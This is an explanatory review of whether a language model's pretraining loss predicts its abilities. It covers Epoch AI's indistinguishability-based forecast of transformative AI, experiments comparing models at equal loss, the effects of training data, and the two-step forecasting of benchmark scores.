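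Human judges are much less efficient than the ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person takes in only a fixed fraction of the evidence in each token, which multiplies K by a constant they call the slowdown. They had no measurements of the slowdown, so Epoch AI polled its own staff, whose median estimate was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. The table applies the formula at odds of 100 to 1, using both estimates of Chinchilla's excess loss and two lower values.

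| Excess loss, nats per token | Ideal judge | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.227 (Chinchilla, original fit) | 20 tokens | 200 | 1,100 | 5,900 |
| 0.157 (Chinchilla, refit) | 29 tokens | 290 | 1,600 | 8,500 |
| 0.05 | 92 tokens | 920 | 4,900 | 27,000 |
| 0.01 | 460 tokens | 4,600 | 24,000 | 134,000 |

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing their stopping points with the ideal judge's would also show whether the slowdown is constant across different kinds of text.

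### From indistinguishable text to ability

The remaining step is Barnett and Besiroglu's assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence". In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, and nearly all games end sooner, the model probably plays at about grandmaster level. For science, the corresponding length is that of a research paper, about 5,600 tokens. On this view, if an expert could not tell a model's papers from real ones at that length, the model would be able to do the research.

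According to the table, with a slowdown of 290, Chinchilla's text would pass as human at the length of a whole paper, but Chinchilla was not close to being able to do a scientist's work. Either human judges are more efficient than this slowdown implies, or being able to write such text doesn't imply being able to do the work. There are several reasons to doubt the inference from text to ability, and the length at which the text would pass is also uncertain.

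The length depends on the scaling law's floor, and becomes more sensitive to it as models improve. For a model with a loss of 1.87, an ideal judge needs 92 tokens if the floor is the refitted 1.82. Lowering that floor by one standard error (0.03) reduces the length to 58 tokens, and raising it by the same amount increases the length to 230. With the original floor of 1.69, the length is 26 tokens. A reader of Barnett's post objected that the fitted floor is only the best loss this kind of model can reach on this data, and need not equal the entropy of the text. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a sufficiently flexible family of models, but conceded that limits such as the context window could make them differ.

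The formula also treats all evidence alike, although some errors matter far more than others. Suppose the conclusion of a 5,600-token paper depends on one number, and the model gives the correct number a probability of 10% where an expert would be certain. The loss on that number is 2.3 nats, or 0.0004 nats per token over the whole paper. The model would usually get the number wrong, but its average loss would barely change. Conversely, a model that overuses semicolons is easy to identify, even if everything it writes is correct. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be an expert with tools and unlimited time, who would presumably check the number. But such a judge notices mistakes much faster than style, which is hard to reconcile with a constant slowdown.

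The scaling law describes general web text, most of which is not expert work. A perfect predictor of that text would reproduce its errors at the rate people make them. One reader asked whether further training on text unrelated to science could keep lowering the average loss without improving scientific ability. Others pointed out that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, and that the thinking behind a short equation can be much longer than the equation. Barnett answered that he had no scaling data for scientific text, and that he used a paper's length as a measure of how long a model must reason reliably. He added that models could already write original poetry, so they were not limited to copying their training text.

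The outcome of a new experiment is partly unpredictable from existing text, and that unpredictability is part of the irreducible loss. An ideal text predictor could write a paper without doing any research, inventing results exactly as plausible as real ones, and no judge could detect this from the text alone. When a reader pointed out that most science requires looking at the world, Barnett agreed. He said the method was meant to predict reliable human-level reasoning over long texts, and that it was questionable to assume economic transformation would follow.

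A model can also have an ability without producing text that is indistinguishable from human text. A program can play Go far better than people and in a style that no one would mistake for theirs. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their result as an upper bound. A model should have an ability by the time its text becomes indistinguishable, but might acquire it long before. Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) likewise describes indistinguishability as sufficient but not necessary. This answers the objection about abilities above the human level, but it leaves out much of what an interpretation of loss should explain. Two models with the same excess loss could both be far from indistinguishability and still differ widely in what they can do, especially after post-training.

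### The forecast and its revisions

Epoch AI used the method to forecast transformative AI, which it defines as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates the computing power needed to reach the required excess loss, then uses trends in investment, hardware and algorithms to estimate when developers will have that much.

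The computing power required is very sensitive to the assumptions. Under the original Chinchilla formula, making the indistinguishable text ten times as long takes about three million times as much computing power. The staff's range for the slowdown, from about 10 to 290, changes the required computing power by a factor of about three billion.

The first version implied a probability of about 12% that transformative AI already existed, as a reader of Barnett's post noticed. Another reader put its median date at about 2041. Epoch AI revised the model several times in 2023 and early 2024:

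- It lowered the probability of requirements near or below the largest training run so far, about 10^25 arithmetic operations, since that run had not produced transformative AI.
- Because the method gives an upper bound, it moved the estimates closer to 10^25, multiplying each distance in powers of ten by 5/7. A requirement of 10^32 operations, for example, became 10^30.
- It updated its estimates of growth in investment and progress in algorithms.

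The last version gives a 10% chance by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. The median had moved about twelve years earlier, and none of the revisions came from a new measurement of the link between loss and ability.

Barnett had said the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, and he did not treat its output as his own forecast. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, he gave a personal central estimate of about 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model with more cautious figures for investment and algorithms from a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, while the tournament's participants put the probability of that below 20%. They therefore disagreed with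 the model mainly about what transformative AI requires.

By October 2026, AI had not brought about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. This fits a forecast that gave such a change a 10% chance by 2025, but only weakly supports it, since any forecast with later dates fits equally well. The forecast is also hard to score because its definition concerns what a system would do if widely deployed.

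The 2026 estimates for a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are a loss of 0.334 nats per byte and a floor of 0.317, which leaves an excess of 0.017. With that excess, the formula implies that an ideal judge would need about 270 bytes of text, or 46 words, to reach odds of 100 to 1. A judge with the median slowdown would need about 2,400 words, a little over half the length of an average scientific paper. But slowdowns from 10 to 290 give results from about 460 to 13,000 words. Even if the fitted floor is exactly right, this range is too wide to show whether the model has already reached its threshold for science or is still far from it.

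## Experiments with the same training data: do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Models are easier to compare with one another than with people, because researchers can give them all the same tests. If models trained on the same text always get the same scores when their losses are equal, then loss captures everything that size and training length contribute, and a developer who knows a model's loss needs to know little else about it.

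The definition of loss does not guarantee that models with equal loss have equal abilities. A model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which ℓ differs from the pretraining loss. First, the pretraining loss is an average over all documents, and models predict some documents much better than others. Second, if the training text contains nothing like the question, ℓ depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with its size even when the average loss is the same.

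### One curve for three model sizes

Du and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens, respectively. All three used the same mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese, the same tokenizer, and a design close to Llama's. The team saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) about every 43 billion tokens, roughly 200 in all, and recorded the training loss at each. This loss should be close to the loss on new text, since 93.4% of the documents appeared only once.

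The team then gave every checkpoint twelve tests, six in English and six in Chinese, without fine-tuning. The table shows the correlation between scores and loss. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in an exact straight line as loss falls.

| What the test requires | English test | Correlation | Chinese test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.982 |
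| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.985 |
| Understanding a given article | RACE | −0.963 | C3 | −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.972 |
| Answering exam questions | MMLU | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.884 |
| Solving maths word problems | GSM8K | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.829 |

When the team plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three model sizes fell on what looked like a single curve on each test. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, two of the models had indistinguishable TriviaQA scores. When the team plotted scores against computing power instead, the three models followed separate curves on most tests.

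The correlations limit how much the scores of different-sized models can differ at equal loss. With a correlation of −0.994, the typical deviation from the straight line is 11% of the spread in scores. If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a checkpoint typically lies about 1 point from the line, and that deviation includes any effect of model size at equal loss. The limit is looser for exams and maths, where the deviations are 43% to 56% of the spread, probably mostly because these scores stay flat at first and then rise, which no straight line can fit. The evidence for a single curve on the four hardest tests therefore comes mainly from looking at the charts.

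A checkpoint saved halfway through training is worse than the best model one could train on the same amount of text. Developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and this works best when the reduction ends at the same time as training. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each with its own complete learning rate schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final scores also fell largely on the same curves regardless of size.

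The team looked for the same pattern in models from other developers. It took losses and scores for four Llama models (7 to 65 billion parameters) from the charts in the original Llama paper. Most points fell on one trend, but during roughly the first 10% of its training, the largest model scored worse than the smaller ones at equal loss. The team suggests that smoothing of the published curves could have caused this, but it had no checkpoints to test the explanation. It could measure the Pythia models' losses itself, and on each of six tests, models of all sizes fell on the same curve.

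Two models can have the same benchmark average even if the larger one knows more about rare subjects. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding by Huang's team that larger models can do better than smaller ones at equal web-text loss. That advantage appeared when the task was very rare in the training text, whereas TriviaQA and HellaSwag each average over more than 10,000 questions, most of which may depend on much more common knowledge.

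### A threshold at a loss of about 2.2

On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start of training. On the exam and maths tests, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. MMLU accuracy, for example, remained around 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and then climbed gradually. The same threshold appeared when the team measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, so they reject the claim that such thresholds come only from all-or-nothing scoring.

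The 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on the four hard tests, though they improved on the other eight. A developer who had trained only these models could not have used their MMLU scores to predict how a model with a lower loss would do.

Earlier researchers had called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones do not. That definition ran into trouble when smaller models with longer training caught up. Llama with 13 billion parameters, for example, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, with less computing power. Du and colleagues propose to define emergence by loss instead. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it:

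score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. The definition explains why an ability can seem to appear at a particular model size. When the amount of training text is fixed, the scaling law reduces to L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is again the number of parameters, N₀ is a constant and L∞ is the floor plus the data term. The loss crosses the threshold when

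N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose (N₀/N)^α is 0.36 nats at 1 billion parameters, α is 0.34, roughly as in the original Chinchilla fit, and L∞ is 2.0. To reach a loss of 2.2, where the ability appears, the size term must fall to 0.2, which takes 5.6 billion parameters. If the developer has more training text, so that L∞ is 1.9, then 1.7 billion parameters are enough. The ability now appears in a model less than a third of the size, at the same loss.

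The shared threshold is puzzling because the four tests are so different. If models learned skills one at a time, as in the quantization model, there would be no obvious reason for English exam knowledge and Chinese word problems to appear at the same loss. The team hypothesizes that these four tests are harder than the others. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but the model receives an article containing the answers with each question, and scores on RACE improved from the start.

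The figure of 2.2 isn't a reliable threshold for other models because, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the tokenizer and the training text. It also comes from only three training runs. The results from other model families can't be used to confirm it, because the largest Pythia model never scores above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the Llama paper has no suitable curves for those tests. Du and colleagues did find clear turning points on three more tasks, from the BIG-bench collection, but they note that new thresholds may not appear at still lower losses.

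### Repeated text and badly chosen settings

Besides changing model size or training length, developers who run short of new text can reach a given loss by training on the same text several times or having another model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tried both with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They used between 30 million and 30 billion tokens from Dolma-3, a public text collection, and added as many as 120 billion tokens of repeats or paraphrases. They trained some models on the same text 64 times.

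The team measured loss on held-out documents because a model can memorise repeated passages. Average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and RACE, followed a single curve when plotted against this loss, for all model sizes and both ways of stretching the data. The team concludes that loss is a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that once the loss is known, further details of the training don't improve the prediction of ability.

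That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. An average over five tests can stay on the curve while individual tests move in opposite directions. On harder tests such as GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, models this small score near chance, so Qin and colleagues measured how much probability the models gave to the correct written answer. This measure also followed a single curve, but it is itself a loss, and a model can predict a worked solution fairly well without being able to produce one. Paraphrasing also changes the training text somewhat. The paraphrases were often questions and answers, which resemble the tests, yet they did not visibly raise scores at equal loss.

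In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two designs of the Transformer, the type of model that includes Llama and most other language models. In a Transformer, each token passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its result to the numbers it received. Normalization rescales these numbers to keep training stable, either before each block's calculations (pre-norm) or after the addition (post-norm). The team drew 1,535 random combinations of settings for models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1 and the number of blocks from 2 to 48. All models learned from the same collection of educational web pages.

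A large model with a badly chosen learning rate can end up with the same loss as a small, well-tuned one. The team plotted scores against loss on several multiple-choice tests and found that models of both designs followed a common trend. The team claims only that models with equal loss have similar distributions of scores, which is weaker than the claim of Qin and colleagues. Two particular models can therefore differ, and on some tests scores do not rise consistently as loss falls. Many scores are also close to chance because the models are so small, and if every model is guessing on a test, the scores cannot show a difference between designs.

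Lourie and colleagues mostly take the link between loss and ability from earlier work and use their own tests to check it. They rely on the link because it lets them experiment on small models, which need much less computing power. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much computing power as training 64 models with 134 million or 1,024 with 34 million. If equal loss means equal ability, researchers can compare designs by how much computing power each needs to reach a given loss, without waiting for models large enough to do well on the tests. The team preferred pre-norm on this basis. They expect the method to fail when the training data changes.

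### Deep and wide networks

The clearest exception comes from much deeper networks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compared two pre-norm models with 3 billion parameters each, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The deep, narrow model had 256 blocks and 1,024 numbers per token, while the shallow, wide one had 64 blocks and 2,048 numbers. In theory, depth should help with reasoning, because each block can build on the results of earlier blocks, so a deeper network can carry out more steps in sequence.

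The wide model finished with a clearly lower training loss, but the two models had almost the same average score on 14 tests. The deep model did better on six of them, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the wide model did better on the other eight. Chen and Wei infer that training loss does not always track test performance, and that depth could improve complex reasoning if deep models were easier to train.

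Another of their experiments complicates this. They trained the deep model at three learning rates and used the best one, 0.006, in the comparison, but they report only one rate for the wide model, 0.003. The last column of the table gives the deep model's scores at 0.003.

| Test (percentage correct) | Wide, rate 0.003 | Deep, rate 0.006 | Deep, rate 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 57.8 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
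| GSM8K | 35.3 | 38.1 | 31.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 52.9 | 55.7 | 46.6 |
| MMLU | 51.5 | 52.9 | 48.1 |
| HellaSwag | 65.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.2 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| WinoGrande | 65.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 52.2 | 52.3 | 49.4 |

When both models are trained at a learning rate of 0.003, the deep model trails the wide one on 12 of the 14 tests, including the maths and exam tests where it had seemed stronger. Changing the rate moved the deep model's GSM8K score by 7 points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models. Deep and wide networks may need different rates, so this comparison isn't entirely fair either. The wide model might also have improved at another rate, so we can't separate the effect of depth from that of tuning in this experiment.

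The 2.8-point gap on GSM8K is also not strong evidence by itself, because the test has 1,319 questions and the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Each column comes from only one training run. The match in average scores despite different losses is stronger evidence than any single gap because it draws on all 14 tests.

In a second example, Chen and Wei compared Keel, their modified post-norm network that remains stable at great depth, with a pre-norm network of the same depth and width. At a learning rate of 0.0015, the pre-norm network had a slightly lower loss, but Keel scored about one point higher on average. Keel's largest advantages were on CommonsenseQA (4.6 points) and the Chinese exam test CMMLU (4.2 points). It scored only 0.2 points higher on GSM8K, and 2.4 points lower on a test of writing short programs. These results don't match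 the idea that using depth better mainly helps reasoning.

In this case, someone choosing between the two designs by loss alone, as Lourie and colleagues recommend, would have picked the one with the lower average score. But when Chen and Wei trained both designs on 40 billion tokens of public web text, Keel had both the lower loss and the higher average score, 68.2% compared with 66.7% for the other design.

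### The size of the exceptions

These mismatches between loss and score are small compared with how much scores change as models improve. In another set of runs, Chen and Wei trained pre-norm models with 32 to 512 blocks on 250 billion tokens each. From the shallowest to the deepest, the average score rose from 37.9% to 57.9%, and the GSM8K score from 9.6% to 49.8%. Keel's advantage despite its higher loss was about a twentieth of the rise in the average, and the deep model's lead over the wide one on GSM8K was about a fourteenth of the rise there. The largest mismatch, on CommonsenseQA, was about a sixth of the rise on that test.

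This comparison is rough because the losses of the deep and wide models are published only as curves, without exact values. If the wide model's loss was much lower, its failure to score higher departs further from the trend than the nearly equal averages suggest. The comparison still shows that a network's design affects its scores much less than its scale and amount of training do.

For models trained on the same text, a large difference in loss therefore reliably predicts which will do better on common tests. Small differences are unreliable if the models also differ in depth, normalization or learning rate. This makes loss less useful to designers, because serious competitors to an established design tend to have similar losses. A lower loss is still some evidence for a design, but the designer has to run the tests to be sure. Loss is a more reliable guide when models differ only in number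 of parameters or length of training. The known exception in those comparisons is rare knowledge, which larger models acquire more easily.

The evidence covers a narrow range of designs. Du and colleagues did not test routed networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or networks that are not Transformers. A routed network can have far more parameters for storing facts without doing more calculation per token. If facts and reasoning depend on different resources, a routed network could have the same average loss as an ordinary one but be better at recalling facts and worse at reasoning. All four teams also used the same method of adjusting parameters during training, AdamW, so their results do not show whether another method would lead to the same curve.

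The largest model in any of these experiments had 65 billion parameters, and the tests consisted of short questions, short texts and small programs. Two models could get the same scores on all of these tests and still differ in how well they do work that takes hours.

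## Experiments that change the training data

The experiments in which models of different sizes fell on one curve of ability against loss all kept the training text the same, or nearly the same. When researchers change the text, the curve moves, and models with the same loss no longer have the same abilities.

### A loss of 2.0 on web pages and on code

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six collections of text. FineWeb consists of general web pages, FineWeb-Edu of educational ones, ProofPile 2 of mathematical text, and StarCoder of program code. SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus are mixtures. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and used the same design and tokenizer. To test whether the patterns continued, the team also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection, using about 20 times the computing power of the largest earlier runs.

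The fitted irreducible loss was 0.85 nats per token for StarCoder, 1.97 for FineWeb-Edu and 2.17 for FineWeb. If these fits are right, a loss of 2.0 is nearly perfect on FineWeb-Edu, impossible on FineWeb and poor on StarCoder. According to the team's formulas, a 20-million-parameter model trained on StarCoder with the smallest amount of compute in the study has a loss of about 2.0. The 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu used 5,000 times as much compute and has a loss of about 2.2. Comparing only these two losses would wrongly suggest that the smaller model is better.

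### The shifted power law

Subtracting the floors removes much of this confusion. The team paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training text, and found that their losses were related by

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses of those texts. The formula is called a shifted power law because the excess losses, L₀ − E₀ and L₁ − E₁, are related by a power law, which the irreducible losses shift. If κ is 1, halving one excess loss also halves the other. Across all pairs of collections, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72.

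The same formula, with other constants, describes three relationships:

- **Train-to-train** links the losses of two models, each on its own training text, as above.
- **Train-to-test** links one model's loss on its training text to its loss on something else. The second floor is then the lowest loss on the test that an ideal model of the training text could reach.
- **Test-to-test** links the losses of two models with different training text on the same test.

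For multiple-choice tests, the team measured the loss on the words of the correct answer, given the question. This loss changes smoothly even while the model's accuracy is still at chance.

A model trained on FineWeb-Edu with a loss of 2.47 has an excess of 0.50. For the step from FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10. Raising 0.50 to the power 1.10 gives 0.467, multiplying by 0.63 gives 0.294, and adding the floor of 0.85 gives 1.14. A model of the same size trained on the same amount of code should have a loss of 1.14 on code. The table shows the same calculation for two other losses. It also lists each model's answer loss on HellaSwag, the test of choosing what happens next, calculated with the team's train-to-test and test-to-test constants.

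| Web model, loss on web text | Code model, loss on code | Web model, HellaSwag answers | Code model, HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 1.48 | 3.05 | 4.03 |
| 2.47 | 1.14 | 2.56 | 3.37 |
| 2.22 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.99 |

In every row, the code model has less than half the web model's pretraining loss but a higher loss on HellaSwag. In the last row, its HellaSwag loss is 0.66 nats higher, so it typically gives each token of the correct answer about half the probability that the web model does. The code model's HellaSwag loss in the last row only just matches the web model's in the first, although by the team's scaling law, getting from the first row to the last takes roughly 600 times as much computing power.

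Models trained on poorly suited text don't catch up with longer training. Fitted curves put the lowest reachable loss on HellaSwag answers at 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. Collections of general text show the same pattern. Even SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, which look similar, differ enough that an excellent model of one would not be an excellent model of the other.

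How much a further reduction in loss helps also depends on the test. For models trained on text with little or no code, each further reduction in pretraining loss improves their predictions of code by less. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, each further reduction helps more. The formula gives a drop of 1.0 nats in a FineWeb-Edu model's answer loss when its pretraining loss falls from 2.97 to 2.47, and another 0.8 nats when its pretraining loss falls by a further 0.25. The team suggests that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late or only when they are large. The quantization model would predict the same.

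### How accurate the predictions are

The curves generally extended well to the six larger models. The team also tried a more practical problem, in which a developer has trained a large model on FineWeb-Edu and made only eight small runs on another collection. The developer wants to know how an equally large model would do after training on that other collection. The table gives the average error in the predicted answer loss, as a percentage of the true value, for four ways of making the prediction.

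| Test | From the FineWeb-Edu models' training loss | From the FineWeb-Edu models' answer loss | From computing power, using the new runs only | Assuming the data makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and maths | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

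A loss-to-loss method was the most accurate on three of the four tests, though sometimes only slightly more accurate than the simple curve based on computing power. Predicting one answer loss from another worked badly on the MMLU humanities questions, probably because the answer losses are noisy. The last column shows how much less accurate the predictions are when they ignore the training data.

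The method did better at predicting pretraining loss itself. The team used eight runs on a new collection and the full set of runs on an old one to produce scaling laws that explained about 99% of the variation in loss among all 88 models on the new collection. Scaling laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%.

All of these predictions depend on floors that are hard to estimate accurately. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect errors in these estimates to be the usual cause when the curves fail beyond the twentyfold range they tested.

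### What moves the curve and what does not

Those experiments used a single network design. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which choices move the curve from general loss to answer loss. They trained models on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of The Pile without copyrighted text, changing one thing at a time. If the new model's checkpoints fell on the old curve, the change had no effect on how general loss converts into answer loss. They also analyzed released models of up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints. Unlike the earlier single-curve studies, theirs included Mamba, a network design that is not a Transformer.

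The team measured the effect of each change as the area between the old and new curves, with both losses in bits per byte. Changing the training data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the network design, model size, context length or optimizer settings gave 0.02 in each case, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01. The first version of the paper also named the tokenizer as a main factor, but the latest version, used here, reports that its effect is generally minor.

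The team directly compared the six models below, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. General loss is the average loss on held-out text from five collections, and answer loss is the average loss on five tests, including the two shown separately.

| Training text | Design | General loss | Answer loss | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
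| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same general loss, 3.58, but their answer losses differ by 0.74. MMLU accounts for more than four fifths of that difference. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag, so calling FineWeb-Edu simply the better collection would be misleading. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, which probably resemble exam questions more than ordinary web pages do. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest general loss, but a much higher answer loss than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

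With one dataset, FineWeb-Edu, network design has a small effect. Mamba has a slightly higher general loss than Llama but an answer loss 0.16 lower, and the team found a similar gap between slightly smaller versions of the two. Some released models also did not fit the expected curve. The team suspects that the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but has not tested this. It also cites earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. The claim that only data matters therefore holds for common designs trained in the usual way.

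### When the loss on the task itself misleads

Answer loss may avoid this problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that error rates on multiple-choice tests followed a different curve for each of six training collections when plotted against pretraining loss, but fell roughly on one curve when plotted against answer loss, with possible exceptions at high losses. If this is generally true, training data affects a score mainly by changing the answer loss, so one can predict the score from the answer loss while knowing little about the data.

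Multiple-choice tests only require a model to compare given answers. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found that writing an answer, in this case a translation, is different. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on web text in one or two languages, saved checkpoints during pretraining, and fine-tuned each checkpoint to translate from English. They then measured the loss on reference translations and BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a model's translation shares with the reference.

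When the pretraining text was half English and half French, the loss and BLEU score for English-to-French translation both improved steadily with more pretraining. When the text was all English and the fine-tuning set was small, the loss kept falling, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining the BLEU score fluctuated and sometimes fell. Pretraining only on German or only on Romanian had the same effect. A developer who watched the loss would have concluded that more pretraining on such text was still helping.

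The experiment measured loss on translations after fine-tuning, not pretraining loss, so it does not directly show that pretraining loss is a poor guide to ability. It shows that even a loss measured on the task can fail to track the quality of what a model writes. The team ruled out the possibility that the translations had become too short, but did not find the cause. Errors that accumulate as a model writes may contribute.

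To describe how well the pretraining text suits a translation task, Isik and colleagues defined an alignment score:

A = P₁P₂ + 0.7P₁ + 0.8P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. For English-to-French translation, an even mixture of English and French scores 1, French alone 0.8, English alone 0.7, and German alone 0. The score does not predict when BLEU will stop tracking the loss. For English-to-German translation, BLEU improved smoothly even after pretraining only on French or only on Romanian, both of which score 0. The team therefore recommends measuring translation quality at several checkpoints to check whether it still follows a smooth curve. The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. With the full translation sets (21 billion tokens for French), pretraining made little difference to BLEU.

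### Choosing a dataset from small runs

A developer who picked the training collection with the lowest loss would train on code, whatever the model was for. The usual alternative is to train small models on each candidate collection and compare their test scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) checked how often this method picks the right collection. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections, with three random seeds each. The collections included C4, FineWeb-Edu, several versions of Dolma and many filtered or mixed variants. Full runs used 100 tokens per parameter, but the team stopped the second- and third-seed runs early for all sizes below 1 billion parameters.

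The 25 collections form 300 pairs. In each pair, the better collection is the one whose billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the collections by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model of that size takes about 2% of the computing power of a billion-parameter model. Some of the errors may be on pairs with nearly equal scores, since for some collections the scores of billion-parameter runs that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

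The team also used several small models to extrapolate a separate curve for each collection, predicting loss from computing power and then score from loss. None of the eight versions of this method led to better decisions than the simple ranking did with the same computing power. Forecasts with small errors can still put two similar collections in the wrong order.

Very small models were enough to rank the collections for ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag required much larger ones. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models did better than guessing. At small scales, the probability a model gave to the correct answer was often a better guide than its accuracy. With that kind of measure, Magnusson and colleagues could pick the better collection more than 80% of the time for MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the computing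 power needed to train the billion-parameter models. At 100 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters.

These results cover only models with up to a billion parameters. They still suggest that a developer can learn useful things about training data from small models, if the developer looks at the models' predictions on the tests of interest and not at their average loss.

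### What a loss figure needs to state

Comparing two models' losses requires a common test text, and the choice of text can determine which model has the lower loss, as with Chinchilla and Jurassic-1. Of the Llama models in the earlier table, the one trained on The Pile has a loss of 2.75 on text from The Pile, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 3.89. On text from FineWeb-Edu, the model trained on The Pile has the higher loss, 3.32 against 2.90. Each model has the lower loss on the kind of text it was trained on, even though the test passages are new to it.

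Models with equal losses on a neutral test text can still have very different answer losses, so readers also need to know what each model was trained on, including when they compare models from different companies. If the training data is different or unknown, the losses show only which model predicts the test text better, and any claim about other tasks needs evidence from those tasks.

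## Forecasting benchmark scores from loss

Developers want to know how well a planned model will do on specific tests before they pay to train it. They can estimate this by training several small models on the same text, measuring their losses and scores, and extending the curves to the size of the planned model. Most teams do this in two steps, forecasting the loss from computing power and then the score from the loss. Loss forecasts have a good record. Forecasting scores from loss works well for averages over many tests and for some individual tests, but fails badly on others, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

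### How two-step prediction works

The first step uses a scaling law. If developers keep the number of training tokens per parameter fixed as they scale up, the size and data terms of the Chinchilla formula combine, at least approximately, into a single power law in computing power C:

L(C) = E + λ × C^(−η)

E is again the irreducible loss, and λ and η come from fitting the formula to the small models. For the second step, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, propose an exponential curve:

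error rate = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that very poor models approach, and k and γ set how fast errors become rarer as loss falls. Since perplexity is e^L, this is the same as a power law in perplexity. Other teams use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing, climbs, and levels off at a ceiling:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(s(L − L₀)))

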